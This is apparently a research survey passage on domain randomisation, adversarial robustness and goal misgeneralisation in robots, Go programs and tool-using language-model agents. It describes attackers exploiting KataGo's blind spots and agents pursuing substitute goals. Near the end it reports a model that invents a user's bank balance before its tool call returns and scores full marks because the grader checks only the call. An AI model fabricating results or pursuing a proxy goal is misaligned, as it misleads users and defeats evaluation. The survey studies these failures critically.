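Agents trained on wide ranges may do poorly partly because few of their training episodes resemble the test conditions. If the simulator draws the five properties independently, all five fall within the range of test values in about one training episode in 32 under broad randomisation, but only about one in 520 under extensive randomisation. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a range that contains the true value is of little use if training almost never samples near it.

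The researchers tested only the best training run for each setting. This favours any range width at which training is unreliable, because the comparison leaves out the failed runs. If wide ranges make training less reliable, typical results for those ranges would be worse than the published ones.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of randomisation ranges by how closely a humanoid robot follows a commanded forward speed. The typical error was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with intermediate ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed. At forward speed, the wide ranges therefore gave larger errors than the intermediate ones but smaller errors than the narrow ones. Three settings are too few to locate the best width, and the researchers had chosen the intermediate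 setting for their own system.

*Robust Neural Policy Distillation of Long-Horizon FCS-MPC for Flying-Capacitor Three-Level Boost Converters* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a network that learned to imitate a controller for an electrical power converter. Training with 30–50% of the full randomisation range gave the best compromise. The network was trained by supervised learning, which suggests that wide ranges can also cause difficulty outside reinforcement learning.

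Wide randomisation ranges can reduce performance even when training succeeds, as with the gripper that squeezed every object as if it were the heaviest. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that this excess caution matters most in fast or precise tasks. It recommends measuring before randomising, and testing the policy both under normal conditions and in settings kept out of training.

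Introducing variation gradually, as OpenAI's ADR did, makes learning easier but does not necessarily make the agent less cautious. In *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Tiboni and colleagues' method, which also widens the ranges gradually, controlled laser pulses about as well as fixed ranges tuned by hand. Its advantage was that engineers did not have to choose the ranges themselves.

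A gradual schedule might also resolve the conflict in the game experiments. Bono and colleagues compared agents trained entirely with noise to agents trained entirely without it. A third group could train in the clean game until its scores levelled off, then move to the noisy one. If that group beat both of the others, the noise was useful but had been added too early.

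## Does randomisation protect against adversaries and wrongly learned goals?

Domain randomisation picks training conditions at random, so a policy trains often on common difficulties and hardly at all on rare ones. That may be enough for wind, worn motors and slippery floors, but it is less likely to help against an opponent who looks for the rare conditions in which the policy fails. It may also leave the policy pursuing the wrong goal if training always rewarded that goal along with the intended one.

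### Rare weaknesses

Suppose a walking robot falls only after ten pushes in one particular sequence of directions, and each push can come from eight directions. There are $8^{10}$ possible sequences, or about 1.1 billion. If a simulator applies ten random pushes per episode, a training run of a million episodes has only about a 0.1% chance of including a single fall. The policy succeeds in about 99.9999999% of episodes on average, so training is very unlikely to correct this weakness.

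An opponent that can see how much the robot wobbles after each push needs far fewer attempts. It tries all eight directions for the first push, keeps the one that unsettles the robot most, and then does the same for the second push and each one after it. After at most 80 attempts it knows the whole sequence and can make the robot fall every time.

The average is still a reasonable measure for a robot that faces only weather and rough ground, because those conditions aren't chosen to exploit its weaknesses, but it is misleading for a robot that people may try to trip or a program that plays against opponents.

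### Training on the worst cases

Two methods from 2017 train for bad cases instead of the average. EPOpt, by Rajeswaran and colleagues, samples many simulators, runs the policy in each, and learns only from the fraction $\alpha$ with the worst results. It maximises

$$J_\alpha(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\big[J(\pi,\mu)\;\big|\;J(\pi,\mu)\le q_\alpha(\pi)\big]$$

where $q_\alpha(\pi)$ is the return that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of simulators from the rest. This quantity is the *conditional value at risk*. With $\alpha=1$ it is the ordinary average of domain randomisation, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the worst case. In the earlier example of slippery and sticky tables, domain randomisation preferred a policy with success rates of 95% and 55% to one with 70% on both. With $\alpha=0.5$, only the worse half of the tables counts, so the second policy wins by 70% to 55%.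 EPOpt also adjusts its collection of simulators as data arrives from the real system.

EPOpt can still miss the ten-push weakness. If it samples a thousand simulators, it trains on the worst hundred, and almost certainly none of those contains the sequence of pushes that makes the robot fail. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, by Pinto and colleagues, replaces the sampling with a second learning agent that applies destabilising forces to the robot. This agent earns reward when the robot does badly, so it learns where to push, and the robot learns to withstand those pushes.

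He and Xu describe both methods as domain randomisation that optimises for the worst cases in the distribution. The resulting caution is useful when engineers know little about the real system and failures are serious, but otherwise it lowers performance unnecessarily. The opponent can find only the weaknesses that its permitted actions expose. If it can push the robot but not change the lighting, training against it gives no protection against a change of lighting.

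OpenAI compared random and adversarial networks in simulation for its robot hand and found that training with an adversarial network does not always prepare a policy better than training with a random one.

### Attacks on Go programs

The most thorough tests of trained opponents come from the board game Go, in which players capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained a second program purely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

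Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without look-ahead search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's computing power. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second attacker, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

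The ring attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It still won 72% when KataGo used ten million search steps per move. Yet the attacker lost to human amateurs. Human experts could use its strategy to beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, then started about 0.08% of its practice games from positions that resembled the ring attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the improved program and two further defences. They trained another copy of KataGo over nine rounds in which it and an attacker learned to beat each other. They also trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different design of neural network, in case KataGo's design made it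 vulnerable.

In every case they then trained new attackers. The table also includes a result from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, for the December 2023 program at 65,536 search steps:

| Defended program | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
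| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by a fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the same fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo is superhuman with as few as 64 search steps per move, so none of these wins depended on a weak setting. The vision transformer needed about 32,768 steps to reach the level of top human players.

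The defences did work against attacks that the programs had trained on. The original ring attacker never beat the version of KataGo that had practised ring positions, and after each of the nine rounds the defended program won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had just faced. But small variations on the ring, which a human would handle in the same way, defeated KataGo again. A different kind of attack, the "gift" attack, led KataGo to sacrifice two stones in a position where an obscure rule against repetition prevented it from recapturing.

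New attacks also took less computing power than the defences. The fresh attacker used less than 5% of the computing power spent on the program it beat, and the gift attacker used about 6%. Still, the nine rounds of training made KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply, as the fall from 81% to 4% shows.

In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu explained that ring-shaped groups are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it has too little data to learn them well. Rings can differ in size, in the stones inside them and in many other ways, and experience with ordinary groups evidently doesn't carry over to them. He expects any one attacker to find and exploit one or two of the resulting flaws and leave many others undiscovered.

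KataGo's problem is therefore like the robot's ten-push weakness, except that far more than one sequence of moves can beat it. Its defeats show that a program can play excellently on average over a huge variety of games and still have weaknesses that a modest search will find. They do not show that random physical noise fails, because KataGo did not train with it. The attackers also had a fixed copy of the program to practise on, which an attacker of a real robot may not have.

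### Noise as a defence against an opponent

Direct comparisons of random noise and trained opponents are scarcer. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an attacker learned which of a player's moves to remove in small poker games. Under attack, a player with standard training averaged a reward of −2.45. A player defended with random removals averaged −2.64, and one defended with stochastic dropout, another random method, averaged −1.82. The margins of error overlap, so there is no evidence that random removals helped, and the benefit of dropout is uncertain.

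*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies attackers that share an environment with their victim and interfere through their own behaviour. It reports that noise-based defences work only against attackers who manipulate the environment, and that one such defence, CAMP, had no effect on trained opponents. When the victim was retrained against known attackers, its robustness collapsed once the attackers changed in number and retrained.

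The choice of attacker can also make a defence look better than it is. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 versions of one attack, each trained with different settings. The strongest 5% of attackers were largely different for each defence. A policy that survives an attacker tuned against another policy may therefore have an undiscovered weakness. Researchers found such weaknesses in KataGo's defended versions when they trained attackers specifically against them.

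### The agent that ran past the coin

An agent can also fail without an opponent if it has learned the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

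This is *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, so it had kept its skills but used them for something other than collecting the coin. In another test, the researchers made the wall at the end passable. The agent ran through it in all 114 cases, which suggests it had learned to move to the right rather than to reach the wall.

The reward was correct throughout, and a program generated the levels' terrain and hazards at random. This variety helped the agent learn to cope with unfamiliar levels, but not to prefer the coin to the end of the level, because the coin was always at the end.

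Randomising friction or colour would not have helped. While the coin stays at the end, an agent that seeks the coin and an equally skilful one that runs to the end take the same route and earn the same reward, whatever the friction or colour. Their average rewards over any range of frictions and colours are therefore equal.

Now put the coin somewhere else in a fraction $p$ of training levels, and suppose that the agent running to the end bumps into the moved coin half the time. It loses an average of 5 points in those levels, so

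$$J(\text{seeks coin})-J(\text{runs to end})=5p$$

With $p=0$ the difference is zero. With $p=0.02$ it is 0.1 points out of 10, which is small but always favours the coin.

Langosco and colleagues tried this by training agents with different shares of randomly placed coins. A share of just 2% greatly reduced the error, and larger shares reduced it further. A reader commenting on jbkjr and Langosco's *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), an earlier account of the experiment, estimated from the graph that the 2% share cut wrong-goal failures to about a third. The reader also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as coin placement became more varied, so the variation may have made the game harder to learn.

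Training needs to vary whichever property coincides with the goal. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it was then given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Varying the line's colour during training probably would have helped, because colour would no longer have predicted the reward.

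### Choosing levels by regret

Engineers could randomise the coin's position because they knew about the problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, looked for a training method that automatically finds levels that reveal such problems. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent that pursues the substitute goal perfectly may do badly at the intended one. A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle is an example.

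Their first theorem concerns training for the highest average return, as in domain randomisation. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average. If the share of distinguishing levels is no more than $\varepsilon$, at least one such policy pursues the wrong goal. For example, a policy that scores perfectly on 99% of levels and zero on the other 1% averages 0.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may accept it. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not that it is likely.

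The alternative is to minimise the largest *regret*, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible return in a level. With $\mu$ now describing a level, the objective is

$$\min_\pi\max_\mu\big[J^*(\mu)-J(\pi,\mu)\big]$$

where $J^*(\mu)$ is again the best return that any policy can achieve. (This has the same form as the worst-case objective that Hu and colleagues analysed for transfer to real systems.) An agent that runs past the coin has high regret wherever the coin is not at the end, so a program that picks levels for their regret keeps presenting those levels until the agent learns to seek the coin.

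Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for this objective loses at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of the available levels. In their main setting, the agent can see which level it is in, so an optimal policy would have no regret in any level. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, however rare.

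Selecting the levels with the lowest returns would not give the same guarantee. If walls completely enclose the coin in some levels, every policy gets a return of zero there, and a method that selects for low returns may keep choosing those levels even though the agent can learn nothing from them. A method based on regret does not select them, because their regret is zero. EPOpt could have the same problem as the low-return method if its worst fraction consisted mostly of simulators in which the task is impossible.

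### How well does it work in practice?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three simple games in which a mouse moves through a maze:

- In the first, the mouse had to reach a piece of cheese that was usually in the top left corner.
- In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish.
- In the third, the mouse collected keys and earned reward for opening chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible, while the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

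With domain randomisation, the mouse pursued the wrong goal in the corner and chest games unless at least about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. Together with the 2% for CoinRun, these thresholds show that a share large enough for one task may be too small for another.

The regret-based methods store levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train the agent on them. One of these methods, robust prioritised level replay, can reuse only levels from the random generator. Another, ACCEL, also edits stored levels to make similar ones. In the corner game, agents trained with every version of these methods learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with a smaller share. Agents trained with the best version of ACCEL learned the intended goal in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to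 0.001%.

That version had an unrealistic advantage, because a separate program solved each maze and calculated the exact regret. In most real tasks, nobody knows the best possible return, so the practical version estimated it from the agent's best score so far in that level. In the chest game, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than plain domain randomisation. The agent seldom got a high score by luck in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated its regret there and chose the wrong levels.

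Regret-based selection also depends on which levels it can reach. When no training level was distinguishing, it worked only if ACCEL's edits could create one. It can give more weight to a distinguishing level that the generator produces once in ten thousand levels, but it can't add a kind of variation that the generator lacks. The reward must also be correct in those rare levels, which is hard to ensure if the designers never thought about them.

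### Can broad variation break correlations nobody foresaw?

Supporters of randomisation can reply that engineers need not identify each misleading correlation. If a generator chooses every object's position, colour and size independently, it removes all correlations between those properties, including ones that nobody has noticed. On this view, the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal because the generator followed a fixed rule for placing the coin, which a more thorough generator would not have had.

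Some evidence suggests that even limited variation in training can do much to prevent agents from learning the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with the coin at random positions in the last 20% of the level. The agent then collected coins anywhere in the level. In a different game, the agent collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed this, because those agents also spent time without monsters. Lengthening episodes is a general change that might have exposed other mistakes too.

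Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with cheese at random positions within a region in the upper right corner. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, so the variation that was enough in CoinRun would not have been enough in the mazes.

Shah and colleagues also describe an agent, MEDAL-ADR, that learned the wrong goal despite training with automatic domain randomisation. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. During training, a partner showed it the correct order. The researchers then replaced this partner with one that always took a wrong order. Training in varied surroundings had taught the agent to navigate well, but it still followed the new partner and collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe its own rewards.

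The researchers in the coin and maze experiments also knew which property to vary. CoinRun's standard levels always have the coin at the right-hand end, and the researchers had built the misleading correlation into the mazes themselves. Those successes show that varying the right property works, but they don't show that broad variation would happen to include it. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, nobody had yet studied whether methods that maximise diversity, such as OpenAI's ADR, reduce goal misgeneralisation.

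Another possibility is to let the agent keep learning after conditions change. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on the game of the same name with the coin at the end of the level. The agent then continued learning in levels where the coin had been moved, and it learned to pursue the coin without receiving any rewards there. With this approach, developers don't have to foresee the change during the original training, but the agent must have access to the changed levels before anyone relies on it.

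In a fair test of the reply, one team would hide a correlation in a game, and a second team, unaware of it, would randomise everything it could think of. If agents trained on the second team's levels still pursued the intended goal when the first team broke the correlation, broad variation would have protected them against a problem the second team had not foreseen.

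## Does training with noise make language-model agents more robust?

A language-model agent handles a request by calling software tools, such as a flight search or a refund system, and reading the results until the task is done. Developers usually train these agents by reinforcement learning with clear requests and tools that work. In use, customers are vague or change their minds, and tools time out or return wrong data.

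In 2026 two research teams treated this mismatch as a reality gap and borrowed the remedy from robotics. They replaced sensor noise with typos and vague users, clutter with duplicate tools, and unreliable motors with failed tool calls. The agents resemble robot policies with memory, because the language model can use the conversation so far when it chooses an action. But most software faults, unlike friction, don't vary along a scale. A timeout and a misleading answer are different kinds of fault, so it is harder to tell when a test goes beyond the training range.

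### How NoisyAgent trains

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) introduced a training method called NoisyAgent and applied it to two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which have about 8 and 32 billion parameters. The tasks came from customer service in retail, airlines and telecoms, and from food delivery, in-store services and travel booking.

A separate language model adds the noise. User noise is set before the conversation starts and makes the simulated customer ambiguous, inconsistent or full of irrelevant detail. Tool noise affects a random subset of calls, which return an error, a truncated answer, misleading information or padding. The customer's underlying goal never changes, so the reward stays valid and the task can still be solved.

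The agent attempts each task many times in parallel, partly under clean conditions and partly under noise. The learning algorithm, GSPO, scores an attempt by comparing its reward $r$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a group of attempts:

$$\hat{A}=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

NoisyAgent calculates the mean reward $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ separately for clean and noisy attempts. To see why, suppose half the attempts are noisy, and 75% of clean attempts succeed but only 25% of noisy ones do. A success earns 1 and a failure 0. If both groups share $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which are each 0.5 here, every success scores +1 and every failure −1. Clean attempts then average +0.5 and noisy ones −0.5, so training encourages what the agent did in clean attempts and discourages what it did in noisy ones, even if it behaved the same way in both. With separate values, both groups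 average zero, and a success scores about +1.7 under noise and +0.6 without it.

Training starts without noise. The team then tracks the gap between the two success rates:

$$\Delta=P(\text{success}\mid\text{clean})-P(\text{success}\mid\text{noisy})$$

When the gap $\Delta$ falls below 5 percentage points, the noise becomes more frequent or severe and affects a larger share of attempts, up to half. The schedule resembles OpenAI's ADR, but ADR requires a minimum score before it increases the difficulty. This schedule can add noise even when an agent fails almost everything, because the gap is then small too. In travel booking, the untrained 8B model succeeded in under 2% of clean attempts, so noise could not have lowered its success rate by five points.

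### What NoisyAgent achieved

The fairest comparison is with GSPO trained without noise. Each cell below gives the average success rate in percent, first for training without noise and then for training with it. The last row is this report's own calculation, which weights each domain by the number of tasks inferred from its percentages.

| Domain | 8B, noisy test | 8B, clean test | 32B, noisy test | 32B, clean test |
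|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 31.8 → 36.4 | 46.5 → 47.6 | 37.7 → 43.2 | 58.6 → 60.3 |
| Airline | 32.5 → 38.0 | 37.5 → 40.0 | 39.0 → 46.0 | 46.5 → 49.5 |
| Telecom | 34.4 → 38.4 | 39.0 → 40.8 | 39.3 → 43.4 | 43.9 → 45.4 |
| Delivery | 16.0 → 21.5 | 21.3 → 22.3 | 23.8 → 28.8 | 27.3 → 29.0 |
| In-store | 15.0 → 16.3 | 23.0 → 24.0 | 17.5 → 22.0 | 30.5 → 32.3 |
| Travel | 2.8 → 4.8 | 4.5 → 5.0 | 7.5 → 9.5 | 9.0 → 9.8 |
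| All attempts | 21.7 → 25.4 | 28.5 → 29.8 | 27.0 → 31.5 | 35.8 → 37.4 |

Noisy training helped in every domain. It removed about a third of the loss that noise causes. For the 8B model, the drop from clean to noisy tests shrank from 6.8 points to 4.4. The result from any single domain is weak evidence. In the airline domain, for example, that model succeeded in 76 of 200 attempts instead of 65. Across all domains, if we treat attempts as independent, gains this large on the noisy tests would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

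The gains on clean tests are less certain. By the same rough calculation, chance would produce them about a third of the time for the 8B model and a quarter of the time for the 32B model. Training with noise did no visible harm on these tests. As with the robot hands, these results compare individual trained networks. The researchers tested each network four times but do not report repeating the training.

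They also tested the 8B model on delivery tasks with parts of the method removed. Training with noise of constant difficulty gave 20.0% on the noisy test, compared with 21.5% for the full method. The difference is six successes in 400 attempts, too few to show that the schedule helps. Putting noise in every attempt gave only 13.3%, lower than training without any noise (16.0%) and barely above no training at all (11.8%). On the clean test this version scored 14.8%, against 21.3% for training without noise. It also had no clean attempts from which to calculate $\Delta$, so it may have lacked the schedule as well as the mix of clean and noisy attempts.

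Chen and colleagues suggest that noise mainly disrupts the step from understanding a request to acting on it. In their example, a customer wants to return a keyboard and a mouse. The untrained model finds both orders but then recommends desk lamps, while the NoisyAgent model processes both returns. The same pattern appeared in 78% of the 23 retail tasks that the NoisyAgent model solved under noise and the untrained model did not. But this comparison leaves out the model trained by reinforcement learning without noise, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have fixed the same fault.

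### Was the test noise familiar?

The noisy test comes from *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shares eight authors with NoisyAgent. Its noise types are nearly the same as those in NoisyAgent's training. Both include ambiguous, inconsistent and redundant requests, and failed, incomplete, misleading and redundant tool outputs. The test also includes erroneous tool outputs, which NoisyAgent classifies as misleading, and users who probe the limits of the agent's knowledge, which resemble the out-of-scope requests in NoisyAgent's appendix. Users who drift off topic are the type least like the training noise, though training did include users whose needs changed.

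Some of the test noise may be harsher than any of the training noise. Wang and colleagues tuned the instructions for their noise generator to reduce a strong agent's performance (OpenAI's o3, for example) as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. A different language model supplied the noise in training.

The test tasks may have been familiar too. According to NoisyAgent's appendix, the training tasks came from τ²-Bench and VitaBench, which were also used for testing, and the paper does not describe a split between training and test tasks. Any overlap would inflate all the scores, including those of the model trained without noise, so it does not explain the difference between the models. But it does mean the evidence is mostly about shifts inside the training range. Leaving one noise type out of training and testing on it separately would have shown more about shifts outside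 that range.

### Training on three classes of fault and testing on a fourth

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, ran a test of that sort. They collected 199 tasks, each of which needs a correct tool call, and disturbed them in 22 ways, each based on a fault reported in real software or a published study:

| Class | Example | Types | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typos, or reworded requests and tool descriptions | 4 | Yes |
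| Action | A second tool with the same name as the right one | 6 | Yes |
| Tool labels (the authors' "reward" class) | The user wants the cheapest option, and a dearer tool has "Budget" in its name | 6 | Yes |
| Runtime errors ("transition") | The first call returns a timeout, a refused login or another error | 6 | No |

The training method ToolRL-DR starts from ToolRL, an existing recipe for teaching a language model to call tools. It keeps ToolRL's code and settings but disturbs its roughly 4,000 training examples. One 3B model, "Full", was trained only on disturbed examples, and another, "Mixed", on about half disturbed and half clean ones. The comparison model was the one ToolRL's developers released, which was trained on clean examples.

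The table gives percentages. A loss is the drop in percentage points from the model's own clean accuracy, and the margins are 95% intervals.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Loss from tool labels | Loss from runtime errors | Accuracy with runtime errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 60.8 ± 7.0 | 44.6 ± 7.4 | 23.7 ± 7.3 | 37.1 |
| Clean training | 63.8 ± 6.5 | 45.0 ± 7.3 | 31.5 ± 7.1 | 32.3 |
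| Mixed | 65.8 ± 6.5 | 36.4 ± 7.4 | 23.2 ± 7.2 | 42.6 |
| Full | 64.3 ± 6.5 | 33.1 ± 7.6 | 23.1 ± 7.1 | 41.2 |

The Full model was trained without runtime errors, yet its accuracy loss from them was 8.4 points (about 27%) smaller than the clean-trained model's. Clean accuracy was practically unchanged. Both models faced the same tests, and a paired comparison shows that a difference this large would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time, although the intervals for the two losses overlap.

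Clean training had made the model worse at handling runtime errors, and ToolRL-DR restored it to its untrained level. In accuracy, the Full model scored 8.9 points higher than the clean-trained model but only 4.1 points higher than the untrained one, so about half of the apparent transfer undoes damage from clean training.

Zhou and colleagues see a dose response, in which more disturbance during training leads to smaller losses. The tool-label results fit that, but on runtime errors the Mixed model did as well as the Full model with half as many disturbed examples. The Mixed model also lost more from typos and rewording than the other two trained models did. The intervals don't cover variation between training runs, because the researchers trained each version only once. They compared each version with a model that another team had trained and selected.

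A further experiment avoids part of that problem. The researchers trained one model on observation and action faults and another on those plus misleading tool labels, with equal amounts of data. On tests with misleading tool labels, accuracy was 18.8% for the clean-trained model, 23.0% for the first model and 30.3% for the second. Training on the other faults alone thus gave over a third of the gain from training that included misleading labels. Coverage would explain why including them helped more, but not why training on unrelated faults also helped.

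The tool-label scores may partly reflect how the benchmark grades two of the six types. In both, it adds a tool with an abbreviated name and accepts only that one, so an agent asked for the capital of Brazil scores zero if it calls the original capital-finding tool, even though that tool is still on the list. No model exceeded 22% on either type.

### Does a habit of retrying explain the transfer?

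Zhou and colleagues attribute the transfer to persistence. After a runtime error, the agent gets another turn and earns full marks if it makes the correct call. Their failure counts allow a full breakdown of the 1,194 tests:

| Response to a runtime error | Clean training | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 386 | 492 |
| Wrong call | 428 | 462 |
| No call | 380 | 240 |

The Full model gave up 140 fewer times. It made 106 more correct calls and 34 more wrong ones, as we would expect if it were just retrying more often. That would be useful, but much narrower than a general ability to cope with unfamiliar faults.

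The benchmark also rewards retrying when it may be pointless. One of the errors is for invalid or expired login credentials, and the agent still gets full marks for repeating the correct call. A real service would probably refuse the second call too, and the better response might be to tell the user. The Full model's accuracy on this error was 21.6%, up from 10.6%. Retrying can also do harm, for example if a payment went through just before the connection timed out.

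Researchers could test the explanation by including cases in which a retry is useless or harmful and checking whether the agent can tell these from cases in which a retry helps. They could also make the same error recur on retries. Zhou and colleagues ran this second test on the clean-trained model, whose recovery from a timeout fell from 47.7% to 14.6%, but not on the models trained with disturbances.

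### How much noise is too much?

An agent can learn less if its tools fail too often during training. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained a 3B model to plan trips, made each tool call fail with a fixed probability, and then tested the model with tools that always worked. Success was stable when up to 5% of calls failed in training, but dropped clearly at 10%. The researchers explain that frequent failures kept the agent from completing plans, so it seldom earned the reward it needed to learn.

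The example trip plans that the agents first learned from averaged 9.2 calls. At that length, at least one call fails in about 38% of attempts if the failure rate is 5% per call, and in about 62% if it is 10%. These figures are consistent with NoisyAgent's decision to limit noise to half the attempts, and with the poor results when every attempt was noisy. The error message may have made matters worse, since the agent read that the tool was "not available" when another call would usually have worked.

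This result puts a limit on how much noise to use, but it doesn't show whether noise makes agents robust, because Wu and colleagues never tested their agents with failing tools. The agents trained with 10% noise might have done better than the others in such a test.

### Do the results apply to larger agents?

Large models have the same weakness. On τ²-Bench, Wang and colleagues found that tool noise cut the success rate of GPT-5.2 from 81% to 61%, and that of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, from 73% to 57%. User noise lowered the rates less, to 72% and 65%. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, runtime errors cost LoopTool, a family of models trained to call tools, 30 points at 8B parameters and 40 points at 32B.

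Evidence that noisy training helps large models is thinner. Meituan, the Chinese delivery company whose researchers worked on NoisyAgent, used a similar noise curriculum to train a 560-billion-parameter model. According to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), performance under noise improved substantially, while scores without noise stayed about the same or rose slightly. This result makes it less likely that only small models benefit, but it is not an independent replication, because Meituan researchers also worked on AgentNoiseBench.

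A bigger limitation of ToolRL-DR is that Zhou and colleagues tested only single requests. They acknowledge that errors can accumulate over longer tasks. An agent that makes dozens of calls has more chances to recover from a mistake, but it can also base later steps on an early wrong answer. NoisyAgent's conversations, which averaged 11 to 14 tool calls per retail task under noise, are closer to ordinary use.

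### Competence is not honesty

Tool errors test an agent's competence, but none of these experiments measured whether noisy training changes the agent's goals or makes it more truthful. NoisyAgent deliberately keeps the customer's goal fixed while varying the conditions, so its noise is not designed to expose goal misgeneralisation.

One of Zhou and colleagues' examples shows that an agent can make the correct tool call and still give the user an invented answer. A user asked the clean-trained model for a bank balance. The model made the correct call but, in the same output, stated that the balance was $1,000, before any tool had replied. It got full marks because the scorer checks only the call. When the test then returned a timeout, the model reported a problem and asked the user for the access token again, and this response received no marks. A measure of honesty would have to score what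 the agent tells the user, including whether it admits that a call failed.
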